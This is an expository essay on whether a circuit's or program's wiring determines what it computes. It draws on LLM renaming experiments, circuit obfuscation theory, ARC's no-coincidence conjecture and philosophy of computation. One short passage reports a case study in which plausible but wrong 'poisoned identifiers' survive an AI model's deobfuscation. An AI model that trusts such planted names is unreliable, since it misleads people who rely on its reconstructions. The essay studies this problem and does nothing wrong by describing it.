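In the contest, the circuit's interface largely determined that decision. The netlists came with their input and output wires already grouped into words, and the tools search for familiar operations using techniques taken from human experts. The circuits also contain no memory, so nobody had to reconstruct a procedure that unfolds over time. With that help, the gates were enough to recover the function in all 30 cases, so the difficulty of reading such netlists is a practical one.

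The proofs concern outputs, so they establish behavioural but not causal faithfulness. Some also match internal signals as intermediate steps, but the method does not require the description to share the original circuit's causal structure.

Tang and colleagues also gave the system 100 truth tables, which contain no internal causes. The same language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted them with and without the specialised tools and had ten minutes for each table.

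| | Equivalent for every input | Also expressed in whole numbers or fields |
|---|---|---|
| With the specialised tools | 100 | 80 |
| Without them | 81 | 74 |

The 80 readable results include multiplications, square roots and an exponential function on 16-bit numbers. For these, behaviour alone was enough to identify the function. The other 20 descriptions match their tables perfectly but consist of operations on single bits, so a reader can compute any output without knowing what the function is. Either these functions have no short description or the system failed to find one. The equivalence check can't distinguish these cases, because it accepts any description that gives the right outputs.

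### Renamed programs: summaries and outputs

Software allows a cleaner experiment because a researcher can change a program's names without changing anything else. Le, Pham and colleagues did this in *When Names Disappear* (2025), using Python code from two collections. ClassEval contains classes, which group data with the functions that use it, and the names in them tend to be descriptive. LiveCodeBench contains solutions to competitive-programming problems, where names are often one or two letters.

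In one experiment, language models summarised the code before and after renaming. Another model, GPT-4o, graded each summary out of 100. The table shows how many points the average grade changed after renaming, with the original grade in brackets.

| Model | ClassEval, whole class | ClassEval, single functions | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −28.6 (from 87.3) | −21.3 (from 65.9) | −3.3 (from 73.4) |
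| Qwen3-Coder 480B | −15.1 (from 87.2) | −6.3 (from 55.9) | −5.6 (from 87.7) |
| DeepSeek V3 | −11.0 (from 87.7) | −4.3 (from 56.2) | −5.2 (from 83.6) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −19.8 (from 86.2) | −7.9 (from 56.0) | +0.7 (from 77.5) |

Renaming harmed summaries of whole classes much more than summaries of competition code. Given a class that implements Minesweeper with its original names, GPT-4o recognised the game and described how a player wins. Without them, it described the code line by line, mentioning updates to a grid and increases in neighbouring cells but never the game. By contrast, models recognised a short competition function that turns a string into a palindrome whether or not it had its original names.

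The judge grades each summary against a reference summary, so a model that correctly describes the grid but doesn't mention Minesweeper will lose marks. The drop in grades therefore combines failures to understand what the code does with failures to guess its subject.

Predicting a program's output avoids this problem, because the output depends only on the code and its input. Le and colleagues tested output prediction on 37 of the more complex ClassEval programs and 96 LiveCodeBench solutions. They replaced names in four ways, using placeholders such as var1, strings of look-alike characters, terms from an unrelated field such as medicine, or misleading names such as compute_max for a function that adds. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions on LiveCodeBench.

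| Model | Original | Placeholders | Look-alikes | Unrelated terms | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

On ClassEval the drops were mostly smaller, and Llama 4 did slightly better with placeholders than with the original names. Accuracy still usually fell, even though the names don't affect the correct answer.

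Losing the meaning of the names explains only part of this. On LiveCodeBench, look-alike strings hurt the performance of all four models the most, even though they carry no less meaning than placeholders. They are harder to tell apart, so a model is more likely to confuse one variable with another. Misleading names did relatively little damage, though they should have done the most if the models relied on what names mean.

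Le and colleagues also tested whether models were recalling memorized answers. They gave the programs new inputs that should produce new outputs and counted how often a model gave the old output anyway. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did so for 13 programs with their original names, but only five with look-alike names and two with misleading ones. For Llama 4, the counts were nine, five and three. DeepSeek V3 never did so on LiveCodeBench, but did for two ClassEval programs with their original names. For some models, then, familiar names partly cue the model to recall an answer seen in training, and removing them shows how well it can follow the code.

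### Names that point the wrong way

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when names contradict the code. They compared the original names, neutral placeholders such as func0 and para0, and names borrowed from a different piece of code. They renamed only functions and variables defined inside each piece, so calls to outside functions kept their names. They used older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.

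Models judged whether a description matched each of 600 pieces of code. GPT-4o-mini was right 88% of the time with the original names, 80% with placeholders and 68% with borrowed names. Shen and colleagues then had the models choose between the correct description and a description of the code the borrowed names came from. GPT-4o-mini scored 99% with both the original names and placeholders, but 76% with borrowed names. Llama 3 scored 99%, 99% and 73% in the same order. Placeholders had somewhat lowered these models' confidence that a description fitted, but the models could still tell which of two descriptions was right. The choice was fairly easy, because the wrong description was usually about something quite different.

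Code completion gave a similar result. Placeholders lowered the success rates of GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 by four points each and raised DeepSeek-Coder-V2's by three. Borrowed names lowered all three rates by 15 to 29 points. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to complete a function that began by computing the average of a list of numbers, the first step in measuring how far they spread around it. The model completed it correctly when the names were placeholders, but when the function was called even_odd_count, it wrote code that compared the number of even values with the number of odd ones.

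*Poisoned identifiers*, names that are plausible but wrong, are a practical problem for people who use language models to make scrambled code readable. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), a case study of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, found that the model kept such names when it reconstructed a program. The reconstruction can then look well explained but mislead anyone who trusts its names.

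People are also sensitive to names. Shen and colleagues cite a study in which descriptive names helped programmers find semantic defects (mistakes in what the code does) faster, though the size of the effect varied with the task and the programmer's experience. Other research they cite found that programmers look for "beacons", familiar fragments that suggest what code is for, and that a misleading beacon can make them misread the code at first.

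### Missing meaning or missing hints

These losses may occur because names carry meaning that the structure lacks, such as a program's purpose, or because names make it easier to find what the structure already determines.

Most of the evidence suggests that names are only hints to the function a circuit or program computes, and that the function can be recovered without them. Apart from the proofs on the 30 netlists, the clearest result is a control experiment in which Shen and colleagues asked models for the type of a variable, such as a whole number or a list. They chose 317 variables whose type the surrounding code determines. Replacing a variable's name changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 points, and none of the differences from the original names was statistically significant. Shen and colleagues also improved a small model's summaries of code with placeholders for names by fine-tuning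 it on such code. The model, CodeT5, scored 19.24, compared with 16.75 when it was fine-tuned on code with its original names. Both versions were tested on the same renamed code, so the improvement must come from what the model had learned to extract from it.

The programs still give their readers more help than a netlist would. When Shen and colleagues removed the names from the averaging function, they left the line `var0 = sum(para0) / len(para0)`. Anyone who knows Python can see that this computes an average, because `sum`, `len` and the division sign keep their usual meanings. An analyst reading a netlist has to work out even that the circuit is adding numbers.

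The case for missing meaning rests on purpose, and an argument supports it better than the experiments do. Suppose a program multiplies a number of hours by a rate and adds a fixed charge. It could calculate a plumber's bill or the price of parking, and renaming turns one program into the other without changing any step. As with the adder and the pair of lamps, the steps do not determine the purpose even in principle, so better models would not solve the problem.

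The summary experiments seem to support this reading but don't isolate it. Minesweeper has distinctive rules, so a capable reader who knows the game might recognise it from the renamed code, and GPT-4o's failure could reflect a lack of practice. Shen and colleagues graded summaries by how many words they share with a reference, and GPT-3.5 scored 14.97 on code with placeholders. It scored 15.04 when they instead shuffled all the code's symbols into a random order, which destroys the program but keeps its vocabulary. Since the scores are nearly the same, they are weak evidence of whether the model understood the computation. To separate the two readings, an experimenter would have to grade what a summary says about the function separately from what it says about the subject, which neither set of summary scores does.

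## Obfuscated programs: complete wiring, hidden behaviour

Missing names are a fairly mild obstacle, since analysts can often work out what a circuit or program computes without them. Some circuits are much harder to understand, even for an analyst who has every gate, every name and a perfect simulator. The causal structure of these circuits determines what they do, so an analyst could work out their behaviour in principle, but this may take more computation than anyone could ever carry out.

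### A circuit that checks a hash

A hash function turns an input into a string of fixed length, say 256 bits. Cryptographers design hash functions so that computing the hash of an input is quick but finding an input with a given hash is extremely slow.

Suppose a circuit takes a 256-bit input and outputs 1 only if the input's hash equals a fixed value, t. One part computes the hash. The other compares it with t, using a NOT gate on each wire where t has a 0 and then 255 AND gates that combine all 256 wires into one output. An analyst can trace every gate and predict the effect of any intervention for any input. She can even say that the circuit checks whether its input hashes to t.

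But she can't say which input makes the circuit output 1. The first steps backwards from the output are easy, because every wire entering the AND gates must be 1, and this gives her the whole hash. Then she reaches the gates that compute the hash, where an XOR gate that outputs 1 could have either of two pairs of inputs, and an AND gate that outputs 0 could have any of three. The possibilities multiply at each step, and most of them lead to contradictions further back, because one wire feeds many gates. Trying inputs one by one would take about 2^256 attempts, or around 4 × 10^51 years at a billion billion attempts per second.

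She may not even know whether such an input exists. If the hash function behaves like a random function and someone picked t at random, the chance that no 256-bit input hashes to t is (1 − 2^−256)^(2^256), or about 37%. If none does, the circuit computes the same function as a single wire held at 0.

The difficulty comes from the circuit's wiring rather than the function it computes. Suppose exactly one input, α, has the hash t. A second circuit that compared its input directly with α would always give the same output as the first, but anyone could read α from the positions of the second circuit's NOT gates.

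### Satisfiability and Rice's theorem

Satisfiability is the question of whether any input makes a given circuit output 1. It belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems where a "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here the evidence is an input that produces a 1. Stephen Cook showed in 1971 that satisfiability is NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for every case of it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Such a method would also make it easy to find an input with a given hash. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

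A "no" answer seems harder to support, because the obvious evidence is a table of every input. Problems where "no" has short evidence form the class coNP, and one of them is whether two circuits always agree. They do if a circuit that XORs their outputs never outputs 1. *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete* (2013) shows that checking equivalence is also hard for circuits whose every step can run backwards. The equivalence proofs for the 30 netlists don't conflict with this, because a problem can be hard in the worst case and still be manageable for the circuits that engineers build.

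A circuit has finitely many inputs, so an analyst with unlimited patience could find out whether it ever outputs 1 by trying them all. For programs with no limit on their running time, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the function a program computes has a particular property, unless all such functions have the property or none do. So no general test can determine whether a program ever outputs 1, however long the analyst waits, though she may be able to prove it for a particular program. Each program's code still fixes whether it ever outputs 1, so the answer is not underdetermined in principle.

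Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, looked for a version of Rice's theorem for circuits. A literal translation fails because some properties are easy to check, such as whether a circuit outputs 0 when all its inputs are 0, which takes a single run. They therefore considered a weaker conjecture, that any property of a circuit's function that can be decided quickly from its wiring can also be decided quickly by just running the circuit on chosen inputs. If this were true, seeing the wiring would never make an infeasible question feasible. They left the conjecture open but, assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert), they disproved a variant that considers only certain circuits.

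### Obfuscation and its limits

Program obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it computes the same function but is unintelligible. The rewritten program must be at most polynomially larger and slower than the original. Defining "unintelligible" is the difficult part.

The strongest definition that Barak and colleagues studied is the virtual black box. An analyst who has the obfuscated code should learn nothing that she couldn't have learned by running the program on inputs of her choice. Formally, for every efficient analysis A of the code there must be an efficient simulator S, which can only run the circuit C, such that

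|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C = 1]| ≤ ε(|C|)

where O(C) is the obfuscated circuit and ε shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the circuit grows.

In 2001, Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for all programs. Their proof starts with two programs that contain the same secret strings, α and β, each k bits long. Program C outputs β if its input is α, and otherwise outputs zeros. Program D takes another program as its input and outputs 1 if that program turns α into β. Anyone with the code of both can run D on C and get 1, however scrambled the code is. Someone who can only query the programs has almost no chance of guessing α, so she can't distinguish C from a program that always outputs zeros, and she misses a fact that she could have learned from the code.

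Combining C and D into one program, with an extra input bit to choose between them, extends the result to single programs. With circuits, the obfuscated C may be too large for D's fixed number of inputs. The proof therefore has D work on encrypted bits, so that the analyst can feed C through it one gate at a time.

The theorem is encouraging for anyone who studies wiring, because it shows that having a system's code can be much more informative than running the system. For the circuits in the final proof, an analyst can reconstruct the original source exactly from any circuit that computes the same function. But these circuits are contrived, and the theorem does not rule out weaker kinds of obfuscation.

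Barak and colleagues proposed one of these, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two circuits C₁ and C₂ have the same size, k, and compute the same function, no efficient analysis should be able to tell their obfuscated versions apart:

|Pr[A(O(C₁)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(C₂)) = 1]| ≤ ε(k)

An extremely slow obfuscator can hide which of two equivalent circuits of size k it was given by searching for the alphabetically first circuit of that size that computes the same function. The result is identical for both circuits, so it contains no trace of which one was the source.

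Building an efficient version took much longer. Earlier attempts relied on new assumptions invented for the purpose, and cryptanalysts broke several of them. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) showed that four better-established assumptions are enough. Two are that certain systems of linear equations are hard to solve when they contain errors, either small errors throughout or large errors in a few places. The third concerns a type of algebraic group that cryptographers use widely. The fourth is that very simple circuits, in which each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits, can generate bits that look random. All four assumptions must hold even against attacks that run for much longer than polynomial time. The result is still conditional, and an obfuscated program could be too large to use even though its size grows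 only polynomially.

### What remains hidden

Indistinguishability obfuscation hides which of two equivalent programs was the source. For example, if a designer pads the XOR and OR versions of the half adder to the same size and obfuscates one, an analyst should be unable to tell which. (The guarantee is about large circuits; the half adder just illustrates the idea.) The obfuscation doesn't hide the input-output function, so anyone can run the four possible inputs and see that the circuit adds.

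The gates of the obfuscated circuit are also visible. An analyst who traces them gets a causally faithful account of that circuit, but not of the one the designer wrote.

The definition gives no direct guarantee about programs that compute different functions, such as a program with a secret trigger and one without. But Barak and colleagues showed that an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator is about as good as any other. Suppose some other method could hide the trigger. Its output would compute the same function as the original program, so once the designer has padded the two to the same size, their indistinguishability-obfuscated versions look alike. Obfuscating the padded original therefore hides the trigger too.

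### Worst cases and ordinary systems

None of this shows that ordinary systems are hard to understand. A designer chooses a hash check or an obfuscated program because it resists analysis, whereas engineers usually want to be able to test and repair what they build. Researchers have found short proofs about the behaviour of some small trained networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has studied mechanisms that nobody can efficiently tell apart. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* concedes that a pathological example "may not be interesting to anyone other than theorists".

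A trained network's weights are designed neither to defeat analysis nor to be readable. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts that if someone adversarially obfuscated a network's weights, standard analysis of the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC plans to watch training and record structure as it forms, which would give the analyst information about the network's history as well as its final wiring.

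Whether worst-case hardness matters for ordinary systems therefore depends on how common inscrutable circuits are. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) study a conjecture about this in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For instance, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, even if it fell short of a proof. In *A computational no-coincidence principle* (Alignment Research Center, 2025), Eric Neyman turned this idea into a precise conjecture about circuits.

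The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate gives different outputs for different inputs. Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which takes C and an advice string π, such that:

- for every C with the property P, there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C for which V(C, π) = 1;
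- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

The property is an outrageous coincidence if the circuit behaves like a random permutation. Of the possible inputs, 2^(2n) end in n zeros, and each has a chance of 2^−n of producing an output that does too. The chance that none of them does is about

(1 − 2^−n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n)

For n = 20, this is roughly 10^−455,000. Neyman suggests one way to generate random circuits, using n² layers of n gates that each have three inputs and three outputs. Fewer than 10^70,000 such circuits exist for n = 20, so chance alone shouldn't produce even one with the property. Yet some circuits have it for obvious reasons, such as a circuit that flips every bit and so turns n final zeros into n final ones. The hope is that every circuit with the property has some structure that accounts for it, and that a short string can identify this structure.

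Replacing 99% with 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which most experts think is false. Given any circuit B with n inputs and one output, one can build a reversible circuit that takes three n-bit strings, x, y and z. It leaves them unchanged if B(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if B(x) = 0. The new circuit has the property P exactly when B never outputs 1, so deciding P is at least as hard as showing that a circuit is unsatisfiable.

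Because the conjecture only asks for 99%, V is allowed to make mistakes on unusual circuits. If B is the hash check, the new circuit visibly passes x and y through, so V could accept it as possibly having the property whether or not an input with the right hash exists. The conjecture could therefore be true without making the hash check any easier.

The explanations may also be of little use to people. Neyman writes that ARC is looking for explanations that a program can use, for example to estimate the risk of rare failures, rather than ones that humans can understand.

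### Status and later results

The conjecture appears to be neither proved nor disproved. Neyman expects that, even if it is true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because they probably can't rule out that some circuit has the property by luck. According to *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a follow-up forum post, a disproof would imply that NP ≠ coNP and therefore that P ≠ NP, which would be a major result. The post's author leans towards thinking the conjecture is false.

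In the comment thread on *A computational no coincidence principle*, ARC's researchers say that many theoretical computer scientists think the principle is false. One commenter objected that most mathematical truths have no explanation shorter than checking them. The researchers replied that the principle covers only properties so unlikely that no circuit would be expected to have them by chance. They had also generated small circuits with such a property, and in each case the reason was obvious on inspection. This is encouraging, but small circuits have little room for hidden structure.

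Dunbar and Aaronson took a first step towards neural networks, which requires random networks whose outputs are nearly independent for different inputs. They showed, using an approximation for very wide networks, that this happens exactly when the activation function σ, which each neuron applies to its input, is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. If two inputs have uncorrelated values at one layer, their correlation at the next is

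E[σ(z)]² / E[σ(z)²]

For the common function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, this value is 1/π, or about 0.32, and the correlation approaches 1 with depth. For tanh, an S-shaped function centred on zero, the value is 0, and correlations shrink towards 0 with depth.

They then proposed a version of the conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The unlikely property is that no input of 1s and −1s makes every output negative. As stated, this doesn't seem unlikely enough. There are 2^n such inputs, and each makes every output negative with probability 2^−n, so if the outputs are nearly independent, around 37% of networks should have the property by chance. V can't accept all of these and also reject 99% of random networks. Using only half of the outputs would avoid the problem.

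Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their version is true. They argue that if the original conjecture holds, it is evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure. If it fails, in their view, inscrutable circuits may be common and people should expect to find them inside AI models. Both inferences extend a result about random circuits to trained networks, which are far from random.

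The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved to a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes as predicting a network's outputs from its internals more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. ARC has made progress on this for random networks, but explaining the structure that training adds is harder. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of that kind.

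## One circuit read as two different computations

A circuit that checks a hash does one definite thing, although an analyst may never work out what it is. A single logic gate's whole behaviour can be listed in a four-row table, with nothing hidden, and the gate could still be computing either of two functions.

In *The indeterminacy of computation*, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021) describe a gate whose wires carry either a low voltage (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or a high one (1.0 to 1.5 volts). Its output is high only when both inputs are high.

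| Inputs | Output | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The third column is the table for AND and the fourth is the table for OR. These are different functions, since AND outputs 0 for the inputs 0 and 1, while OR outputs 1. But both readings imply the same voltage on every wire, including when someone forces a wire high or low.

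Every function of 0s and 1s has a partner like this, called its dual, which you get by swapping 0 and 1 throughout the function's table. The ten two-input functions that depend on both inputs form five pairs of duals, including AND with OR, and XOR with XNOR, which outputs 1 when its inputs match. A NOT gate is its own dual, because swapping 0 and 1 leaves its table unchanged. Fresco and colleagues point out that any circuit made only of self-dual parts computes the same function whichever voltage means 1.

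That protection works only if every wire follows the same convention. If high means 1 on a NOT gate's input and 0 on its output, the output bit always equals the input bit.

### An adder under the inverted reading

The same swap turns the half adder's XOR and AND gates into XNOR and OR gates, so the inverted circuit no longer adds in the ordinary way. A short calculation that works for adders of any size gives the function it computes instead.

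Suppose the wires compute s = a + b, where a and b have n binary digits and s has n + 1. Inverting the reading turns every 1 into a 0 and every 0 into a 1, so an n-digit number x becomes 2^n − 1 − x. Writing a′, b′ and s′ for the inverted numbers,

s′ = 2^(n+1) − 1 − (a + b) = 2^(n+1) − 1 − (2^n − 1 − a′) − (2^n − 1 − b′) = a′ + b′ + 1

The inverted circuit adds its inputs and then adds 1. With four-bit inputs, for example, 3 + 5 = 8 becomes 12 + 10 + 1 = 23.

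| | Voltages | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | low low high high | 0011 = 3 | 1100 = 12 |
| Second input | low high low high | 0101 = 5 | 1010 = 10 |
| Output | low high low low low | 01000 = 8 | 10111 = 23 |

The extra 1 comes from the missing carry input. Many adders have an input for a carry from another circuit, and an adder without it behaves like one whose carry wire is always low, which means 0 under the first reading and 1 under the second. If the carry wire counts as an input, c, the circuit computes a + b + c under the first reading and a′ + b′ + c′ under the second, which is the same function.

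An adder with a carry input is self-dual, although its individual gates aren't. It adds three numbers under both readings, but the numbers differ: the wires that stand for 3 under one reading stand for 12 under the other. Knowing what function a circuit computes therefore isn't enough to determine what its states represent.

### Signed numbers and multiplication

Readings can also differ when high means 1 throughout. In the usual code for signed numbers, the leftmost of four digits counts as −8 instead of 8, so 1111 means −8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = −1 rather than 15. Suppose an adder receives 1111 and 0001. Its five output wires show 10000. Someone using unsigned numbers reads all five and gets 15 + 1 = 16. Someone using signed numbers ignores the leftmost wire, reads 0000 and gets −1 + 1 = 0. The same adder can give both correct answers because reading a leftmost 1 as −8 instead of 8 lowers the number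 by 16, and changing a total by a multiple of 16 leaves the last four output digits the same.

The unsigned and signed readings sometimes differ on whether an output is correct. If the inputs are 0111 and 0001, the last four wires show 1000. Under the unsigned reading this is correct, because 7 + 1 = 8. Under the signed reading the result is 7 + 1 = −8, an error programmers call an overflow. The gates are working normally in either case.

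Other circuits can fit one reading better than the other. A circuit that identifies the larger of two numbers has to rank 1111 above 0001 if they are unsigned and below it if they are signed, so the two versions need different gates. Tang and colleagues' language model used this kind of clue to infer from a circuit's responses that the circuit treated a sum as signed.

Stranger readings are possible if the digits don't have to keep separate meanings. Suppose someone reads the pattern for n as the remainder when 3^n is divided by 17. The sixteen patterns then stand for the numbers 1 to 16, each exactly once. The patterns for 3, 5 and 8 now stand for 10, 5 and 16. Under this reading, the adder that turned 3 and 5 into 8 has multiplied 10 by 5 and given the remainder when 50 is divided by 17, which is 16. If the reader ignores the leftmost output wire, the adder multiplies modulo 17 correctly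 for every pair of inputs. A slide rule works on the same principle, since its user adds two lengths and reads the result as a product.

### What survives relabelling

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a general condition for two causal models to describe the same system. Let Run(L_i) be the state that model L reaches after an intervention i. Let τ translate the states of L into the states of another model, H, and let ω translate the interventions. The models match if

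τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention that ω covers. In words, intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening. For the gate, τ swaps 0 and 1 on every wire, and ω turns "set the output to 1" into "set the output to 0". The condition holds for every intervention, so no experiment on the gate can show that it is AND rather than OR. This is underdetermination in principle, and it arises in a system with three wires.

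| Claim | Does it survive relabelling? |
|---|---|
| Forcing both inputs high makes the output high | Yes |
| Each wire has two states that affect the others differently | Yes |
| One input combination gives a different output from the other three | Yes |
| The gate computes AND | No |
| The wires low, low, high, high stand for 3 | No |
| 0111 + 0001 = 1000 is an error | No |

The third row shows that relabelling has limits. Even if every wire has its own convention, the gate can become OR, NAND or NOR but never XOR, because XOR gives 0 for two of its four input combinations and 1 for the other two. The indeterminacy is therefore much milder than the kind Hilary Putnam argued for, in which every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton. Proofs that certain netlists add or multiply still hold, given a choice of which state is 1 and which wire carries the most significant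 bit.

An investigator could try to avoid choosing by saying that the gate computes either AND or OR. Fresco and colleagues reply that this answer predicts the gate's behaviour but is less informative than either answer alone, and that stopping there would be premature. They recommend looking at what surrounds the gate.

### Where low ends and high begins

Both readings of the gate agree about which voltages count as the same state, but readings can differ on this too. In *Content, Computation and Externalism* (2001), Shagrir describes a gate with three voltage ranges: low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) and high (over 5). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise.

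Someone who counts voltages above 5 volts as 1, and low and middle voltages as 0, will find an AND gate, while someone who draws the line at 2.5 volts will find an OR gate. If one input is low and the other high, the output is in the middle range, which counts as 0 on the first reading and 1 on the second, as the two gates require. Shagrir's full device has a second gate. With the line at 5 volts, the pair forms a half adder, and with the line at 2.5 volts, it is two OR gates.

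Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* that philosophers have treated two problems as one. One is how to group physical states, as with the three voltages. The other is what the groups mean, as with the inverted adder. A full causal description can avoid the grouping problem by listing all three states, but then it no longer includes AND, OR or addition.

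### Whether content fixes the computation

Philosophers disagree about what makes a physical process one computation rather than another. Shagrir argues that it depends partly on content, meaning what the system's states represent. In his view, one system can implement several formal structures at once, as the three-range device does, but cognitive scientists describe it by the structure behind the task it performs. The system's internal properties can't determine which structure that is, because they support all of the structures equally. Shagrir argues that the sensors feeding the system can't determine it either, so he concludes that content does.

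Shagrir illustrates this with an imaginary component of the visual system that works out depth from differences between what the two eyes see. In another creature, a physically identical component belongs to the auditory system and works out properties of sounds. If the two tasks rely on different groupings of the same voltages, he says, the components perform different computations. He denies that this makes computation a matter of opinion. A scientist can choose whether to study depth perception, but that choice doesn't affect whether the component extracts depth.

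The content he requires consists only of formal features of what the states represent, such as which objects belong to the same class. If a system that sorted green objects from red ones started sorting round objects from rectangular ones instead, it could still be performing the same computation. Such content can distinguish AND from OR, but it wouldn't distinguish a program that calculates a plumber's bill from one that calculates the price of parking.

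Sprevak (2010), in *Computation, individuation, and the received view on representation*, also argues that computation has to involve content, which may be of any type. One of his reasons is that a gate that runs on water and a gate that runs on electricity can both compute AND, although their inputs and outputs have no physical properties in common. He concludes that the two gates are equivalent because their states represent the same things.

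Piccinini (2008) holds in *Computation without Representation* that computational states get their identity from their functional properties, which a description of the mechanism can specify without saying what anything represents.

Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, goes further and relies on physical structure alone. He imagines a circuit that contains the gate from the first table and its mirror image, whose output is low only when both inputs are low. The voltages are enough to tell the two gates apart, but not to tell which one is the AND gate. Dewhurst thinks this physical difference is enough to say what each gate computes. On his view, whether a gate is AND or OR is not a fact about its computation.

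On Dewhurst's view, the water gate and the electrical gate perform different computations. He concedes that, taken to its extreme, his argument might imply that no two physical systems ever perform the same computation, and says he is unsure how best to respond.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo tries to avoid this problem. According to *Long-arm functional individuation of computation* (Fresco, 2021), he ignores the particular voltages and counts only the differences that a device responds to and how it transforms them. The water gate and the electrical gate then match. But without the voltages to distinguish them, the gate and its mirror image also seem to match when each is considered on its own, since swapping the words "low" and "high" turns one table into the other.

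These philosophers disagree more about the word "computation" than about the gate. Dewhurst says that Shagrir and Sprevak are right that a gate's logical status is indeterminate until someone assigns or identifies its content. That agreement matters more than the dispute for anyone trying to recover meaning from causal structure. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Frances Egan avoids the conflict in another way, by holding that a physical system computes addition if a suitable mapping exists from its states to numbers. By that standard, the adder computes both a + b and a + b + 1, because a mapping exists for each.

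### Whether observers create the computation

John Searle took the freedom to relabel further, arguing that formal symbols are not part of physics and that the wall behind him was running the WordStar word processor, because some pattern in its moving molecules had the same form as the program. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, place him in a tradition that includes Spencer and co-authors, who argue formally that computation is relative to an observer, and Alexander Lerchner (2026), who uses "abstraction fallacy" for the mistake of treating an abstract computational description as a physical process. These writers mainly argue that computation can't produce consciousness, but their claim about computation would apply equally to an adder.

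Bishop and Nasuto add that even a description of a mechanism depends on an observer's choices. They hold that the physical facts alone don't determine which states to distinguish, where the system ends or how to interpret it.

Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, reply that labels are arbitrary, whereas a choice of variables and boundaries can be wrong. The same sequence of voltages could be read as Beethoven's Fifth or as stock prices, and both readings give the same predictions. But if someone groups a circuit's wires badly, the resulting model will predict effects that interventions fail to produce. The observer is describing a causal organisation that already exists.

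This seems right about causes, and it explains why relabelling doesn't support Searle's wall example. Someone can match a pattern in the wall to one run of WordStar, but nobody has shown that disturbing the wall's molecules would change its later states as the program requires. However, the reply doesn't settle whether the circuit computes AND or OR. Ma and Kanai propose that a property belongs to the system itself only if it survives every relabelling that preserves the system's structure. "High only when both inputs are high" meets that condition, but "computes AND" does not.

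Ma and Kanai also suggest that a system's own dynamics can determine the right level of detail, once the boundaries and possible interventions are fixed. One measure they mention is effective information, which scores how well the system's states, when set by intervention, distinguish what happens next. For the three-range gate, with every input combination equally likely, the score is the entropy of the output. It is 0.99 bits for the three-state description and 0.81 bits for each two-state one, so the description that mentions neither AND nor OR scores highest. No measure of this kind could separate the two-state descriptions, because their tables are mirror images. Ma and Kanai leave open whether relations to the environment, or the system's purpose, also help determine the computation.

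### Adding the surroundings to the causal structure

In practice, a gate receives signals from some devices, drives others, and has users and a history. All of these are causes and effects, so perhaps the reading is undetermined only because the investigator has left them out of the analysis.

Widening the boundary slightly sometimes seems to settle what a circuit computes, but not always. Fresco reports Shagrir's example of a gate connected to an arm that moves only when both inputs are high. Shagrir accepts that this would make it an AND gate, with no need to mention content, though the example assumes that moving, rather than staying still, is the positive result. Shagrir then gives the three-range gate an arm with three responses: almost no movement, medium movement and high movement. The gate computes AND if only high movement counts as positive, and OR if medium movement counts too,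 so the grouping problem that arose at the wires arises again at the arm.

Piccinini would extend the boundary as far as an animal's sense receptors and muscle fibres, and Fresco extends it further, to the outside world and to evolution. He imagines a brain circuit that rodents share. It has one input for hunger and one for the sight of food, and its output makes the animal look for food. A hopping mouse does best if it searches only when both inputs are positive, while a golden hamster, which hoards, does best if it searches when either is positive. Natural selection has therefore given the circuit the function of computing AND in the mouse and OR in the hamster.

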